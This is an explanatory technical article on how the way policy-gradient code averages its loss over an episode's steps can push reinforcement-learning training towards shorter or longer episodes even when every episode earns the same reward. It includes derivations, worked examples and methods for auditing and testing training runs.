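# Reward leakage through episode length in reinforcement learning

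## What a constant reward should teach, and how episode length interferes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and a training algorithm makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Reward leakage through episode length is a fault in the algorithm's arithmetic that makes attempts systematically shorter or longer even when every attempt earns the same reward.

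Suppose an agent can finish its task in one step or two, earns 1 point either way, and starts out taking each route half the time. Since the reward gives it no reason to prefer either route, a sound algorithm should leave these frequencies unchanged, apart from some noise. But if the training code averages the signal over the steps of each attempt, which is a common default, each step of a two-step attempt counts half as much as the only step of a one-step attempt. With a learning rate of 0.1, this reduces the two-step route, on average, from half of all attempts to a tenth within about 265 updates, while the logged reward stays at 1.

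### Episodes, policies and weights

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to termination. For a language model, it is either one response or an interaction of several turns. An episode ends when the task is over or when it is truncated at a limit on steps or tokens. Its length is the number of steps, and a step can be an action, a turn or a token, depending on the setting. Length is usually random. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on the bot's choices and the user's replies.

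The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in situation s. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models by treating the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The reward typically arrives once, at the end.

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ. The probability P(τ) of a whole episode τ is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses to them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's share of that sum does not depend on θ. It therefore drops out of the gradient, ∇, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. As OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, derives, one term per step remains:

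∇log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies this sum by a number computed from the episode's result, the outcome weight w(τ), and takes a small step of size α in the resulting direction:

θ ← θ + α · w(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

A positive weight makes every action in the episode more likely, and a negative weight makes them all less likely. In the simplest version, the weight is the reward, R(τ). When the only reward comes at the end, a clever opening move and a wasted move in the same episode get equal credit, so the algorithm needs many episodes to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

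That sorting is noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a reference value, the baseline b, and use what is left, the advantage:

w(τ) = R(τ) − b

Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* state that this subtraction does not change the policy gradient on average, provided the baseline does not depend on the action just sampled. The baseline may depend on the state, the time step or the episode so far. Much of the trouble with length arises because an episode's final length does not meet this condition, since it depends on actions the policy has yet to take.

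Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and that many language-model projects now use, gets its baseline from a group of attempts. It samples G responses to one prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

By default, GRPO then averages the loss over the tokens within each response, then across responses. Ignoring the clipping that limits each update, the update follows (1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Lᵢ is the length of response i and the inner sum is over its tokens. If every response in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and this term vanishes. (Code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation that divides the advantages, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) So GRPO is safe with a constant reward, but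 only because the advantages are zero, since the update still divides by length.

### Why equal weights cancel

Give every episode the same weight c, sum the log-probability terms over the whole episode, and the expected update is zero. The proof takes three lines, with Σ_τ running over all possible episodes:

E[c Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = c Σ_τ P(τ) ∇log P(τ)

c Σ_τ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) = c Σ_τ ∇P(τ)

c Σ_τ ∇P(τ) = c ∇(Σ_τ P(τ)) = c ∇1 = 0

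The top line writes out the average. In the middle line, P(τ) cancels because the gradient of log P(τ) is the gradient of P(τ) divided by P(τ). The bottom line holds because the probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument one token at a time.

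Suppose the agent with two routes has a single parameter, the log-odds of taking the longer one, and has no choice to make at its second step. Suppose also that it currently takes the short route nine times in ten. In units of the learning rate, each short attempt moves the log-odds towards the short route by 0.1, and each long attempt moves them back by 0.9. In ten typical attempts, the nine short ones move the log-odds by 0.9 in total, and the one long attempt cancels this.

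Dividing by length cuts the long attempt's push from 0.9 to 0.45 and leaves the short attempts' pushes unchanged, so the net update now favours short attempts. The same happens at the fifty-fifty start, where both pushes were 0.5 and the long one falls to 0.25.

Whether training pushes towards shorter or longer responses depends on the sign of the weight left after subtracting the baseline. *TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) works through the opposite case, in which responses of length one and two both earn zero and the baseline b is positive, so every response has the same negative weight. The expected update is zero when summed over the response, but when divided by length it equals b/2 times the gradient of the longer response's probability, so training pushes towards longer responses.

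The cancellation requires that the episodes come from the current policy and that all of them be included, since discarding some by outcome or length changes the average. Even then, only the average parameter update is zero. A single update generally is not, and because behaviour is a nonlinear function of the parameters, average length can still change by an amount that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

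### What counts as leakage

Leakage is a systematic push on behaviour through episode length when every episode is meant to receive the same reward. Several other things also change episode length during training and are easily confused with leakage.

Length-dependent weights distort learning when episodes differ in reward, because they change how strongly the policy learns from the difference. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, which documents a system for training web-browsing agents, reports that failed attempts average 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. Dividing by length therefore weakens the signal on each step of a typical failure by a factor of about 2.4 relative to a success, and the policy drifts towards longer attempts. Success still earns more reward, but long failures are penalised too weakly. A run with constant reward could not reveal this problem, since it would contain no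 reward difference to distort.

A designer may also want short episodes and build that preference into the objective by penalizing each step or discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the example in *Reinforcement Learning*, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Anyone who reads the configuration can see this preference and dispute it. In language-model training the discount factor is commonly 1, as Yang and colleagues note, so a push towards brevity there needs another explanation.

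Random drift is harder to tell apart from leakage, because it also appears under constant reward. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, every action the agent samples becomes more likely. If the agent happens to take the short route a few times early on, it will take that route more often and reinforce it again. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They set up a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, used a baseline of −1, and ran 100 training runs at each of three learning rates. The policy settled on the worthless option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest learning rate to the largest. These percentages should not carry over directly to REINFORCE, because the experiment used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes bigger steps after rare actions, and they prove a more favourable result for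 the ordinary version. Still, drift sometimes overcame a real difference of a whole point, and under a constant reward there is no difference to counteract it. Drift has no preferred direction, so from a fifty-fifty start, runs that drift towards long episodes should be about as common as runs that drift towards short ones, whereas leakage pushes all of them the same way.

In real training runs, these causes occur together. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates advantages with a second, learned network. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. They argue that PPO, as commonly configured, spreads the final penalty over a roughly fixed number of tokens near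 the end and then divides by the full length, so the penalty shrinks as the response gets longer. This fits the two-route example with the sign reversed. But a plot of loss against length is not enough to establish whether the growth came from the divisor or from another part of PPO, such as the learned network.

In their companion run with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the advantages were zero, as the formula requires, yet responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, a separate penalty for departing from the original model, which is probably smaller for short responses. That penalty was included deliberately, though presumably not for its effect on length. A change in length under constant reward is therefore a reason to suspect leakage, but finding the cause takes further work.

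### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "reward leakage" comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and is not supposed to see the task's reward. Most simulated tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, so termination reveals information about the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, modified their simulated robotics tasks to keep such information out of the environment. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that an uninformative reward, the same positive number at every step, could take a simulated hopping robot to about a third of expert performance. Staying upright prolonged the episode, so the robot collected more reward. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the reward-shaping literature had described agents looping to collect points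 as early as 1999.

Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, called this problem "reward leakage" and argued that it was probably under-reported, because many standard test environments have episodes of variable length. The documentation for imitation, a software library for this kind of training, calls termination an "information leak" and says that on two popular benchmark tasks an algorithm only needs to learn whether the reward is positive or negative.

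Episode length affects the training signal differently here than in the opening example. In imitation learning, each step earns the same amount, so the total grows with length, whereas in outcome-weighted training, every episode has the same total, and dividing it by the number of steps makes the amount per step depend on length. In both cases, the policy changes in response to a signal that does not distinguish good behaviour from bad.

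From 2025 the problem reappeared in language-model training, mostly under the name "length bias". Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth in the length of GRPO-trained responses to the divisor Lᵢ. This is distortion in the sense used above, because their groups mixed right and wrong answers. Opinions differ on how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance in an ordinary GRPO step and that the bias has a greater effect in GSPO, a related method that works with the probability of whole responses. The question is still open for agents that act over many turns, and *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (November 2026) proposes new ways to control how much influence an episode gains from its length.

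### An objective nobody wrote down

People who oversee a training run usually inspect the reward function and watch the reward curve. In the two-route example, both look fine because the function returns 1 and the curve is flat. The preference for short episodes comes from the line of code that averages the loss, where few reviewers would look for it. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly designed reward to score well without doing the task. Here the agent is not exploiting the reward, and changing the reward would not help because nothing is wrong with it.

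It also leads observers to misread what a model has learned. They have often taken longer responses during training as a sign of emerging reasoning ability. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO after extra mathematical pretraining, its scores and response length rose together, as that interpretation would predict. Without the divisors, much of the growth in length disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

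## Working out what a weighting rule really rewards

Replacing the constant c in the proof that equal weights cancel with a weight w(τ) that can differ between episodes turns the expected update into the gradient of the average weight. The weight therefore acts as the reward, whatever the reward function returned. Anyone who can read the loss code can then work out on paper which way a run will drift when every episode earns the same reward.

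### The effective-reward identity

Let S(τ) stand for the sum Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) over an episode, which equals ∇log P(τ). If the algorithm multiplies S(τ) by w(τ), the expected update is

E[w(τ) S(τ)] = Σ_τ P(τ) w(τ) ∇log P(τ)

Σ_τ P(τ) w(τ) ∇log P(τ) = Σ_τ w(τ) ∇P(τ)

Σ_τ w(τ) ∇P(τ) = ∇ Σ_τ P(τ) w(τ) = ∇E[w(τ)]

The first two lines work as they did for a constant weight. In the last line the gradient moves outside the sum because w(τ) is a number computed from a finished episode. Changing θ changes how often that episode happens but not its weight. This is what "holding w fixed" means, and training code does it by blocking gradients through the weight. If w is the same for every episode, its average cannot change and the update is zero, as before.

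This mathematics is not new. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive REINFORCE by the same steps, with the reward in place of w. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, states the identity for any function of the trajectory and then applies it to one divided by length. In practice, the identity gives a way to find the effective reward, the quantity whose average the update increases. The effective reward is the product of everything that multiplies ∇log π in the code (the reward, the baseline, any rescaling, any divisor), written as a function of the episode.

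A weighting rule can favour certain lengths even when its average loss is the same at every length, so checking the loss can't replace this exercise. Fatemi and colleagues based their argument about PPO on the average loss, which shrinks with length when the final penalty reaches only the tokens near the end. The setting λ controls how far back the penalty reaches. At λ = 1 every token carries the full reward r, and the average loss is the same at every length, apart from errors in the learned value network. But averaging over T tokens still multiplies S(τ) by r/T, so the update follows the gradient of E[r/T]. When r is negative, this pushes towards longer responses, at least until the value network has learned to predict r and the advantages vanish.

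### A choice between two steps and eight

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. With probability p it enters an episode of 2 steps, and otherwise one of 8 steps. Both earn 1. The parameter θ is the log-odds of the short episode, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and p starts at 0.5. The remaining steps are forced and contribute nothing to the gradient. That leaves S = 1 − p for the short episode and S = −p for the long one, so the expected update is

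p(1 − p)(w_short − w_long) = 0.25 × (w_short − w_long)

A positive update favours the short episode, which has 2 steps, over the long one, which has 8. If the code sums the loss over steps, both weights are 1 and the update is 0. If it averages the loss within each episode, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and the update is 0.25 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 0.094. A reward of 1 at every step gives totals of 2 and 8, and the update is 0.25 × (2 − 8) = −1.5, which favours the long episode.

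The table applies the identity to the common rules. T is the episode's length in steps, and c is the constant reward, which the agent receives once at the end, except in the row where it receives c at every step. The last column sets c and the constant divisor to 1.

| Rule | Effective reward | Push if c is positive | Push if c is negative | Update towards the 2-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
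| Summed loss, constant divisor | c | none | none | 0 |
| Per-episode average | c/T | shorter | longer | 0.094 |
| Reward c at every step, summed loss | cT | longer | shorter | −1.5 |
| Final reward discounted by γ per step, summed loss | cγ^T | shorter | longer | 0.014 (γ = 0.99) |
| Pooled average over N episodes | c divided by the batch's total steps; the leak is about (c/N) ∇(1/E[T]) | shorter | longer | 0.047 (N = 2) |

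On the average path with a learning rate of 0.1, the per-episode average takes about 350 updates to raise the short episode's share from 50% to 90%, and discounting at 0.99 takes about 2,300. A reward of 1 per step instead raises the long episode's share to 90%, in about 20 updates.

Many implementations weight each action only by the rewards that come after it, but the per-step reward still amounts to an effective reward of cT. Shen and colleagues show that the rewards that arrived before an action contribute zero on average, so dropping them makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value.

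Two length effects can also cancel. If every step pays c and every action is weighted by the episode's total reward, averaging over the episode's T steps gives cT/T = c, and the leak disappears. If each action is instead weighted only by the rewards from its own step onward, the cancellation is exact only for the first action. The action at step t then has weight c(T − t + 1)/T, which rises with T when t > 1, so a push towards longer episodes remains. Relying on this kind of coincidental cancellation would be unwise.

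"Shorter" in the per-episode row is imprecise, because the rule increases the average of 1/T, which doesn't always reduce average length. Suppose the agent can choose between a route that always takes 5 steps and a gamble that takes 1 step half the time and 20 steps the other half. The safe route has an effective reward of 0.2 and the gamble 0.525, so training moves the agent towards the gamble, and average length rises from 5 towards 10.5. This happens because very short episodes contribute most to the average of 1/T. Shortening an episode from 2 steps to 1 adds 0.5 to the effective reward, while shortening one from 8 to 7 adds less than 0.02.

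The leak can still be significant for language models, whose responses run to thousands of tokens, because the ratio between the lengths matters more than their absolute size. The push between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens is a thousandth of the push between 2 and 8, but dividing by length also shrinks the signal from real reward differences by the same factor, and practitioners choose the learning rate to compensate.

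### Pooled averages and batch size

In a pooled average, the code adds up the loss over every step in the batch and divides by M, the total number of steps. One episode's weight then depends on the lengths of all the others, so the single-episode identity does not apply directly. It does apply if the whole batch counts as one large episode. The probability of a batch of N independent episodes is the product of their probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of their S(τᵢ). All of them share the weight c/M, and therefore

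E[(c/M) Σᵢ S(τᵢ)] = c ∇E[1/M]

In a large batch, M stays close to N times the average length, so the right-hand side is roughly (c/N) ∇(1/E[T]). The leak still favours shorter episodes when c is positive, but it shrinks as the batch grows.

For N = 2, the sum is short enough to do by hand. A quarter of batches contain two short episodes. Their S terms add up to 1 over 4 steps, so the update is 0.25. Another quarter contain two long episodes, whose S terms add up to −1 over 16 steps, so the update is −0.0625. In the mixed batches, the S terms cancel and the update is zero. The average update is 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.047. The large-batch formula, 0.06/N, is a poor approximation at N = 2, where it gives 0.03. It is a fair one at N = 8, where it gives 0.0075 and the exact figure is 0.0087. At N = 64, the exact figure is 0.00095 and the two nearly agree.

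The leak shrinks as the batch grows because a single episode barely changes a large divisor. A batch of N = 64 episodes contains about 320 steps, and swapping a short episode for a long one changes that total by less than 2%. The response to a real reward difference instead approaches the true policy gradient divided by the average episode length as N grows. At N = 64, the leak therefore has about the same effect as if the short episode really earned 0.02 points more.

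That protection can weaken under gradient accumulation, in which a program processes a batch too large for the hardware in pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the model. If each piece divides by its own step count, the relevant N is the size of the piece. Splitting the 64 episodes into eight pieces of 8 and averaging the results brings the leak back up to 0.0087. Pieces of 2 give 0.047, and pieces of 1 give 0.094, the same as the per-episode average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that gradient accumulation can reverse the balance between short and long sequences. Dividing every piece by the step count of the full batch avoids the problem.

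Some papers describe the pooled average as the length-biased rule. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training language-model agents, lists the pooled and per-episode averages as the two rules most used in practice. It warns that pooling may bias training towards long trajectories because they contribute more tokens. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, chose the per-episode average for their image-search agent for a similar reason. They rewrite each trajectory's contribution as its average step gradient times a weight, and under pooling that weight grows with the trajectory's length.

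The identity does not support treating equal influence per episode as neutral. S(τ) is a sum over steps, and the cancellation under constant reward requires the whole sum. In the 2-step/8-step example, giving episodes equal influence produces a larger leak than pooling does, and the leak that remains under pooling favours short episodes.

Fan and colleagues are right that a batch is noisier when a few long episodes supply most of its steps. It behaves like a smaller batch, with its size divided by one plus the squared ratio of the lengths' standard deviation to their mean. For equal numbers of 2-step and 8-step episodes, this factor is 1.36, so a batch of 64 episodes behaves like one of about 47. The noise makes updates less reliable but doesn't push them in a particular direction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, found no single answer to the separate question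 of which rule trains better on real rewards.

### Three conditions for a leak

For a constant reward to leak through the averaging of the loss, three conditions must hold together:

- the policy can influence how long episodes last;
- the weight depends on length;
- the weights do not average to zero after the baseline.

Each condition matters because the expected update in the example is a product, and any one of them can set a factor to zero.

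Suppose a coin toss in the environment, not the agent's choice, decides whether an episode lasts 2 steps or 8. The weights under the per-episode average are still 1/2 and 1/8, but both actions now receive the same average weight, 0.3125, so the update is zero. A task with a fixed number of steps is safe for the same reason. As a control, Schwab ran a small simulated task with every path set to 100 steps. Once he had matched the initial step sizes, training with and without the division by length gave the same curves to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

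If the agent can again choose the episode lengths but we divide by a constant, both episodes have a weight of 1. The weighting treats them the same even though their lengths differ.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward of 1 changes the per-episode average's weight to (1 − b)/T and the update to (1 − b) × 0.094. The update is zero at b = 1. At b = 0.5 half the leak remains, and at b = 1.5 the update is the same size as at b = 0.5 but favours the long episode. The leak is therefore proportional to the gap between the baseline and the reward, and it changes direction when the baseline exceeds the reward.

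The condition applies to an average because rewards can be noisy without being informative. If a broken grader awards 0 or 1 by coin toss, a baseline of 0.5 leaves weights of +0.5 and −0.5 before the division. These weights average to zero at each length, and so does the update, although individual updates still vary. Baselines taken over a batch of different tasks, and filters that discard some episodes, can make these averages nonzero.

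Subtracting a baseline helps only when length enters afterwards, through the divisor, and not when the reward itself grows with length. With 1 point per step, the average total is 5, and subtracting it leaves weights of −3 and +3. Although these average to zero, the update is still 0.25 × (−3 − 3) = −1.5, because the subtraction lowers both weights equally and the update depends only on the difference between them. A baseline doesn't help with a discounted final reward for the same reason. The third condition therefore applies to leaks that come from averaging the loss, but only the first two apply to leaks in the reward itself.

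### When the rewards differ as well

The identity also covers episodes with different rewards, where the result is distortion. Dividing by length after subtracting a fixed baseline gives the weight (R − b)/T, and the expected update splits into

∇E[R/T] − b ∇E[1/T]

Neither term is the gradient of E[R], the quantity the designer cares about. Schwab constructed a case in which this difference makes the agent worse at its task. The policy chooses among three outcomes: a failure that takes 100 steps (probability 0.1), a success that takes 1 step (0.1) and a success that takes 100 steps (0.8). A success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.9.

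The effective rewards are then −0.009 for the failure, 0.1 for the short success and 0.001 for the long success. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0099, almost all of it due to the short success. Each outcome has its own adjustable preference, and the expected update changes that preference by the outcome's probability times the gap between its effective reward and the average. The preference for the short success rises. The long success is below average and by far the most common outcome, so its preference drops by 0.0071, compared with 0.0019 for the failure. Because the failure's preference drops so much less, failure becomes slightly more likely.

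This takes an extreme gap in length. With these probabilities, the short success must be about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes before the update direction becomes harmful. Schwab checked a grid of 1,176 policies and found no harmful directions at length ratios of 10 or below, but 156 at a ratio of 100. Distorted updates can still be useful, and training can recover from a wrong initial direction. In Schwab's longer simulation, which he designed to show the effect, average reward started at 0.855. After 512 episodes, it had fallen by 0.0036 with length division and risen by 0.0213 without it. By 8,192 episodes, the version with length division had reached 0.971, compared with 0.955 for the version without it.

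The baseline also limits how far the term "effective reward" applies. In practice b follows the policy's recent results, so an episode's weight changes during training. Schwab proves that the resulting updates are in general not the gradient of any fixed function. With a moving baseline, the effective reward therefore gives the average direction of the next update, but training as a whole may not be maximizing any function. Under constant reward, this problem doesn't arise if the baseline always equals the reward, because every weight is then zero.

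### Where the identity stops being exact

The derivation averages over episodes drawn from the policy being updated, an assumption that large training systems often break. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes language agents whose episodes last minutes and finish at unpredictable times, so workers keep generating episodes with an old copy of the model after the trainer has updated it. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

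In the 2-step/8-step example, suppose the old copy chooses the short episode 40% of the time and the current policy chooses it 50% of the time. With a summed loss and a constant reward of 1, the expected update should be zero, but averaging over the old copy's episodes gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each episode's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Here the ratios are 1.25 for the short episode and 0.83 for the long one, which makes the expected update zero.

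Engineers limit these ratios because large ones make training unstable. Capping them at 1.2 leaves an update of −0.01. PPO's clipping has a stronger effect because a positively weighted action contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds the limit. The short episode therefore drops out of the sum, and the update becomes −0.25. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that, in general, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update when the ratios are limited. In this example, the update pulls the policy back towards the old copy regardless of episode length, and its sign would be reversed if the old copy had preferred the short episode. On a plot of episode length, however, the effect could easily be mistaken for leakage. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes it when reward is constant, because every weight is then zero.

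The optimiser's handling of the gradient is a further complication. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which concerns training a model on a teacher's judgements of its own responses, limits its gradient results to the stage before gradient-norm clipping and AdamW, a popular optimiser. Norm clipping shrinks any gradient above a set size, and it can create a push where the identity predicts none. In the earlier example, nine pushes of 0.1 towards the short route cancelled one push of 0.9 the other way. If the agent is updated after every episode with gradients clipped at 0.5, the nine pushes still add up to 0.9 but the opposing push shrinks to 0.5, which leaves a net push of 0.4 towards the short route.

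AdamW instead divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, so the raw sizes in the table are a poor guide to speed. In the 2-step/8-step example, the per-step reward pushes 16 times as hard as the per-episode average, but its gradients are also 16 times as large, so the division cancels this difference. With one episode per update, both rules initially move the log-odds by about half the learning rate each time, in opposite directions.

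## Testing a training run for leakage

The effective-reward identity predicts which way a run will drift, but clipping, stale data and the optimiser can also change episode length, so the prediction needs checking against the run. Reading the code and auditing a saved batch require no training. Testing with constant and random rewards takes several short runs, and comparing weighting rules on the real task requires the most training.

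### Reading the loss code

The aim is to write down the effective reward. Likely sources of leakage are divisors, masks (which select the tokens that count) and any normalisation the code applies separately to each piece of a batch. Replacing the reward with a constant c in that expression then gives the predicted leak.

Testing for leakage requires checking the code as well as the paper's formula, because one project can use several rules for weighting attempts. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on three text-based benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). They subtract the average reward of the other attempts in the group on ALFWorld, standardise rewards within the group on WebShop, and use raw success with no baseline on ScienceWorld. If every attempt in a group succeeded,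 their plain GRPO runs would give each attempt a weight of 0 on ALFWorld and WebShop but 1 on ScienceWorld. The same loss code could therefore leak on one benchmark and not on the others.

Masks can also hide a length preference. Excluding truncated episodes from the loss gives them an effective reward of zero, so if every other episode has a positive weight, training pushes the policy to finish within the limit.

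Normalising by piece is harder to spot. Code for multi-turn agents often stores each turn as a separate row so that the model has less text to process at once. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* includes a correction that gives every episode the same total weight, but only if the code averages the whole group at once. Suppose episode A has one row and episode B has three rows of the same size. If the code averages all four rows together with this correction, each episode carries half the weight. If one piece holds A and the first row of B, another holds the rest of B, and the code normalises each piece before averaging the two results, A carries 3/8 of the weight and B carries 5/8.

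Someone reading the code can miss a setting that a configuration file overrides, and the code doesn't show how large an effect will be in practice.

### Auditing a frozen batch

To test for leakage, an auditor can take a batch of finished episodes, hold the policy fixed, and set every advantage to the same constant. The auditor then records the number that multiplies each step's ∇log π and plots it against episode length T. A flat line means every step gets full weight, while a line that falls as 1/T means the code divides by length.

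Published audits usually plot the total weight of each episode or action against its length. These plots are easy to misread because the intended result depends on the goal. The total should rise in proportion to length if every step counts in full, but researchers who want each episode or action to have equal influence aim for a flat total. Ma and colleagues sorted ALFWorld actions from one training seed into quarters by token count. When their method, FACTOR, used a pooled average, the mean weight was 0.95 in the shortest quarter (up to 6 tokens) and 1.35 in the longest (17 or more). They report that the longest quarter had 1.35 times the weight of the shortest, but their figures imply 1.42. Averaging within each action first made the weight exactly 1.00 in every quarter, by construction.

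The corrected figure shows that long actions no longer have extra influence on the loss, but not that the rule is neutral, because dividing each action's loss by its token count favours short actions whenever the weights are positive on average. If the uncorrected weights simply followed token count, the longest quarter of actions would have at least 17/6, or about 2.8, times the weight of the shortest. The reported ratio is lower, so the weights must reflect something besides length. Anyone repeating this audit should state exactly what they are adding up.

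*Outcome-Mass Alignment* goes further and compares whole gradients. The audit takes groups of eight real attempts, some successful and some not, and computes one gradient vector per attempt. It then combines these vectors under different weighting rules. One correction computes the group's mean and standard deviation from episodes instead of rows, so that a 50-turn failure no longer counts 50 times in them. The other gives each episode equal total weight. The table shows how each correction changed the size of the gradient in five batches, compared with the uncorrected rule. The cosine is 1 if the two corrections, applied separately, give gradients in the same direction, and −1 if they give gradients in opposite directions.

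| Failed-to-successful token ratio | Episode statistics only | Equal weight only | Both | Cosine between the two single corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (WebShop) | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 1.14 (ALFWorld) | 1.19 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 0.261 |
| 2.17 (ALFWorld) | 1.93 | 2.72 | 1.30 | −0.421 |
| 3.59 (ALFWorld) | 2.41 | 3.46 | 1.31 | −0.506 |
| 8.78 (ALFWorld) | 2.44 | 5.05 | 1.60 | −0.368 |

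The choice of rule hardly mattered when failures and successes had similar lengths. When failures were much longer, applying either correction alone changed the gradient a great deal, and the two effects partly offset each other.

A small example suggests why. Suppose a success has one row and a reward of 1, and a failure has three rows of the same size and a reward of 0. Averaging the reward over rows gives a baseline of 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, and their average over the four rows is zero. Correcting the baseline to 0.5 but still weighting by rows gives an average of (0.5 − 3 × 0.5)/4 = −0.25. Weighting the episodes equally but keeping the old baseline gives (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = +0.25. With both corrections, the average is zero again. Fixing either fault alone therefore creates a net weight, which is one of the conditions for a leak.

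The audit also checks the code by altering the batch. Doubling the rows of failed attempts left the gradient unchanged where the rule used episode statistics, and doubling their token weight left it unchanged where the rule equalised episodes. The gradient changed under rules without the relevant protection, as it should. For a summed loss with a constant divisor, duplication is the wrong check because extra tokens should add to the sum. A better check is to cut a row in two or process the batch in different pieces, which should leave the gradient the same apart from rounding.

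The audit can't detect effects of clipping or stale data, because it sets the old and current policies equal and takes no optimiser step. A single batch is also a poor guide to training. In all seven batches in the full audit, the gradient with both corrections had a cosine similarity of at least 0.927 with the uncorrected gradient, yet training with the combined rule produced more successful ALFWorld agents.

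### Running with a constant reward

The most direct test is to replace the reward function with a constant and track episode length, keeping tasks, prompts and step limits unchanged. The constant should be given once per episode, because giving it at every step, as in the imitation-learning experiments, itself makes total reward depend on episode length. The baseline must differ from the constant, and zero is the simplest choice.

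Leakage can be tested by training several seeds with a constant reward of +1 and the same seeds with −1. Leakage through a divisor is proportional to the constant, so it should change direction when the sign changes. Random drift has no consistent direction in either set of runs. A KL penalty or entropy bonus does not depend on the reward's sign, so its direct effect should be the same in both.

This gives a simple way to separate the effects. Let Δ₊ and Δ₋ be the average changes in length across seeds in the positive and negative runs. Then

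leak ≈ (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2

sign-independent effects ≈ (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

The approximation works only for short runs. Once the positive and negative runs have produced very different policies, the same rule affects them by different amounts.

The amount of data the test needs depends heavily on the weighting rule. In the earlier choice between 2 steps and 8, with one episode per update, the per-episode average moves the policy by 0.094 per update in units of the learning rate, with a standard deviation of 0.156. After about 11 episodes, the accumulated leak is twice the standard deviation of the random drift. Under a pooled average with 64 episodes per batch, the leak is 0.00095 per update against a standard deviation of 0.0125, so reaching the same ratio takes about 700 updates, or 45,000 episodes. A flat length curve in a short run therefore doesn't rule out a small leak.

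Fatemi and colleagues in effect ran the negative half of this test when they trained with PPO on four unsolvable problems, and responses grew longer. A matching run on the same problems with a reward of +0.5 would help separate the effect of the divisor from causes that don't depend on the reward's sign. With PPO, the early updates matter most, because the value network hasn't yet learned to predict the constant reward.

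A change of direction does not prove leakage. If the trainer uses episodes from an old copy of the policy without correcting for it, the resulting push also reverses when the reward changes sign. The test is cleanest with one update per batch, on fresh episodes. Even then, it cannot detect distortion, which requires real differences in reward.

### Why GRPO passes with a constant reward

This test misleads most often with GRPO. GRPO's advantages are all zero when every episode in a group earns the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) proves that, with or without clipping, only a separate KL penalty can then change the policy, if the run has one.

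So the run passes whatever the code divides by, and the pass is no guide to groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

Overwriting the advantages with a constant after GRPO has computed them tests the averaging code itself. With every advantage set to +1, the default per-episode average should shorten responses, and with −1 it should lengthen them. This shows how dividing by episode length would affect response length if the advantages stopped averaging to zero, for instance because of a mistake in the baseline.

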